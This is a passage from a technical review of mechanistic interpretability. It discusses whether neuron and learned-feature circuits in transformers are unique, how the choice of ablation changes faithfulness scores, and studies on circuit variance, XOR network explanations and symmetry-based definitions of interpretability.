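For now, neurons are the better starting point for circuits in late layers, because they need no error nodes and account for nearly all the agreement between transcoders and the original MLP. The case for learned features is stronger in early layers, where few features resemble neurons, and for concepts that no single neuron represents. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model truly represents the phrase and colour features they found. A transcoder feature can have a clear meaning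 even if it summarises several neurons whose combination no later layer uses as a unit.

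## When circuits in different bases all pass the test

A circuit made of neurons and a circuit made of learned features can both reproduce the same behaviour, so passing an ablation test doesn't settle which of them describes the network's steps. The usual argument from a circuit to the model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network in the new basis computes the same function as the original.
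2. A circuit in the new basis passes its ablation tests.
3. Each ablation in those tests matches a definite intervention on the original network.
4. So the circuit explains the original network.

A rotation of the residual stream can meet the first and third premises exactly. But even if all three hold, they show only that the directions in the circuit are enough to produce the behaviour on the tested prompts when everything else in the original network takes its replacement value. They don't show that the network uses those directions as separate variables.

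In the capped example from earlier, a layer holds x = (1, 1), and the next layer adds the two coordinates and caps the result at 1. Zero ablation gives these results:

| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output with the circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/√2, after a 45-degree rotation | 1 | 0 |

All four circuits reproduce the output. Ablating the circuit itself shows that x₁ alone and x₂ alone are incomplete, but it doesn't distinguish the pair of coordinates from their sum. The pair suggests two redundant signals, while the sum suggests one. Since the next layer depends only on x₁ + x₂, both descriptions predict the same output for every other value of x. A researcher needs some other reason to choose between them, for example that two different attention heads write x₁ and x₂.

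### The score depends on the ablation

The second premise is also less definite than it looks, because a circuit can pass one ablation test and fail another. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, the one for the Mary-and-John prompts. Its discoverers had mean-ablated the components outside the circuit and recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

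- Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score. The median was well over 100% when they respected the token positions named in the circuit.
- Interchange ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating at every token position, including those that belong to the circuit, lowered the score.
- Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave higher scores than averaging first.

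Another experiment used a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program, so the correct algorithm was known. The program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge in this network carries nothing useful except the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so interchange ablation of this edge changes nothing, and by that test the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so by that test the edge is necessary. Three search algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but only because they used interchange ablation while the answer key was based on zero ablation. With a matching key, all three found the circuit perfectly.

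Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Testing the Mary-and-John circuit with mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, while zero ablation removes it, so the circuit must include it. A comparison between circuits in two bases is therefore fair only if the researcher converts the replacement values to the new basis along with the coordinates.

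### Different edges with the same effect

Two studies from June 2026 show how much circuits can vary even with a fixed method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed only how common the prompt words were in a task where the model continues a sequence like "A B C D ... A B C" with "D". They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text, and added a control group drawn from all four. For each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted a circuit from each of three prompt samples per group, for a total of 75 circuits.

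Overlap here is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 for circuits from the same band. Most of the variation came from drawing a new sample of prompts, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

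The circuits also worked outside the band they came from. In the largest model, they gave the right answer on 88% of prompts from their own band and 86% of prompts from the others. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five bands recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. Transfer was weaker from common words to rare words. In the largest model, circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words, while circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger.

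The paper also reports that edges found in only one group helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own group. This range needs some caution because the reported gains equal the entire gap between the edges common to all groups and the full circuits, yet the paper also states that edges found in only one group add almost nothing.

To check whether the method could miss a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised table, with the first token indicating which rule to use. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, circuits for different rules had an average overlap of 0.211, while circuits for the same rule averaged 0.789, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So the method can detect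 separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

"One mechanism" is still a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In one experiment, the researchers copied the whole residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, and the model gave the first prompt's answer. But this worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the stream may already contain the answer. In that case, copying it would work even if the model had found the answer by different steps in the two bands.

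The study also shows how lenient a test can be. Many circuit studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Doing this for the edges common to all groups raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, compared with keeping only the selected edges. The replacement value mattered just as much. Circuits in the three largest models got 88% to 96% of answers right under interchange ablation but were near chance under zero ablation.

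### Different templates, different circuits

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) examine what happens when the prompts come from a new sample, when their wording changes, and when the score is computed separately for each prompt.

They trace part of the first kind of variation to the attribution method. For circuits, researchers often compute integrated gradients by moving the model's input in K equal steps from the comparison prompt to the original, giving the gradient g_k at every step the same weight. Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead weight it by how far the activation a_k moves during that step, a score called conductance:

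```
integrated gradients   Σ g_k · (a_K − a_0)/K
conductance            Σ g_k · (a_(k+1) − a_k)
```

Conductance and integrated gradients along the input path can rank the same edges differently. Suppose the input t goes from 0 to 1. One branch of the network has activation t³ and adds its square to the output, so it contributes 1. Another has activation t and adds 0.8t, so it contributes 0.8. With many small steps, conductance gives the correct 1 and 0.8, while integrated gradients give 0.5 and 0.8, which reverses the order. Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. In tests on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, conductance produced circuits that overlapped across prompt samples at least as much as those from integrated gradients.

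Circuits still depended on wording under a better scoring method. Researchers scored 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small one at a time and compared the circuits. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the Mary-and-John and year-comparison tasks, and in Pythia-160M. The researchers conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because the task can be phrased in endless ways.

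They tested whether training models to have few nonzero weights would help. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser. But circuits for different tasks did too, so the model may be reusing the same neurons for unrelated purposes.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' results suggest that low overlap is not proof of different algorithms. Wu, Tonin and Cevher infer redundant algorithms mainly from overlap, and do not systematically test whether a circuit from one template works on another. Their case is still fairly strong, since an overlap near zero is much lower than 0.37. They also describe an intervention, using a circuit from a different prompt, that should have encouraged plural verbs but made the model favour singular ones.

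Variation between individual prompts is less worrying. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had a faithfulness score within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but for some larger circuits the score was off by about 80. Such extreme scores mostly occur when the full model hardly shows the behaviour, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If the full model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the faithfulness score is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2.

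### Every explanation of a small network

In a large model, researchers can only sample the circuits that pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check all of them. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They tried deleting every possible combination of nodes and edges and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then tried to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that each gate matched its neuron's activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

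They then started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that could store each algorithm's intermediate results. They accepted a place if swapping its activations between inputs always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches in total.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates.

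So many circuits and interpretations passed partly because the criteria were lenient. A circuit passed if it gave the right answer on XOR's few inputs, even if its raw output differed from the full network's. An interpretation passed if some set of thresholds separated the activations correctly. The networks are also tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, although they think someone would have to show why. But they searched only among the original neurons, so the non-uniqueness they found doesn't depend on a change of basis. Allowing rotations of the hidden layers would add more candidates.

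### Reasons to prefer a basis

Researchers have several possible reasons for treating one basis as closer to the network's own steps.

The argument for using neurons as the basis is that the network applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. But the effects of these nonlinearities can cancel in the next layer. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is z for every input. In the neuron basis the network has two gates, while in a basis that includes their difference, it just passes z on. The neuron description lists the operations more literally, but it suggests a decision that doesn't affect the next layer. This criterion also doesn't determine a basis for the residual stream, where no nonlinearity acts on single coordinates.

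One way to choose between these circuits is by sparsity, since a basis that needs fewer parts gives a shorter explanation, which is easier to check. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity couldn't narrow the candidates to one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different algorithm. A more serious objection is that selecting for sparsity can favor a false mechanism, as it did in Olah's absolute-value network.

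Directions that recur across inputs and training runs are less likely to be accidents of one sample, but a method can produce the same error every time. Principal components are highly reproducible, but several of the leading ones in the modular-addition networks seemed irrelevant to later layers. Stability across separately trained networks is weaker evidence still, because two networks may solve the same task differently, and a basis that suits only one of them can still be right for that one.

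**Prediction of new interventions.** If a circuit correctly predicts the effects of ablations that weren't used to find it, it has passed a test that a wrong mechanism could have failed. This is the best of the four reasons for trusting a particular circuit, but it can't be used to choose between exact bases. A full description in any exact basis predicts every intervention correctly, because every intervention can be translated into that basis. Predictions differ only when researchers leave out part of the description, and the result then depends on which interventions they test. Researchers should therefore fix the list of interventions before comparing bases, because otherwise they can make either basis look better.

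### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose to replace informal criteria with a formal definition. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property unchanged. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of the function |z|, which has the same value when z changes sign. Barbiero and colleagues suggest that a model is interpretable to a given user if it meets four conditions:

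- Inference equivariance: translating an input into the user's terms and predicting the answer gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
- Information invariance: the model can work from a much smaller summary of the input without losing anything relevant to the answer.
- Concept-closure invariance: translation keeps each concept attached to the same objects, as when "black" becomes "noir".
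- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

The second condition is included because testing the first alone would take too many checks. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰, and the user's prediction would have to be right for all of them.

This definition can favour one basis over another, but for reasons that concern the user. An invertible change of basis preserves all the information in a layer, so the information invariance condition doesn't distinguish a basis from its rotation. The conditions on concepts and structure can distinguish them, because they favour coordinates that match human concepts and combine in simple ways. But a replacement model that gives the right outputs, uses familiar concepts and has a simple structure could meet all four conditions and still reach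 its outputs by steps that the original network doesn't take. This isn't a problem for Barbiero and colleagues' main aim, which is to guide the design of interpretable models, because there the interpretable model is the one in use. However, their definition doesn't supply the missing premise for a circuit in an existing network.

The main rebuttal comes from *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a claim about a model should specify the quantity it is about, the interventions that would measure it, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. By this standard, ablating a circuit measures the effect of that ablation on the tested prompts and is "not yet a unique localisation". Training a sparse autoencoder yields a basis that reconstructs the data sparsely, but doesn't rule out other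 bases that would do as well. Narrowing the set of explanations takes new evidence or a further assumption, so calling one of these bases interpretable isn't enough.

Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. They also describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. If the pairs vary enough, a theorem guarantees that the method recovers the varying concepts, apart from their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. The guarantee is a better reason to prefer a basis than sparsity alone, but it depends on assumptions that may fail for a trained language model, where nobody has the true list of concepts.

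### Can several explanations be equally good?

Méloux and colleagues also consider no longer requiring a single explanation. If the aim is to predict or control a model, several explanations may serve equally well. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but predict the same motion.

The comparison fits two exact bases well, because their predictions never differ, but it fits the 85 XOR circuits less well. Those circuits give the same outputs on XOR's inputs, but they can imply different results when a particular neuron is removed from the full network. If two explanations differ in this way, at least one is wrong about the network, even if both have passed every test so far.
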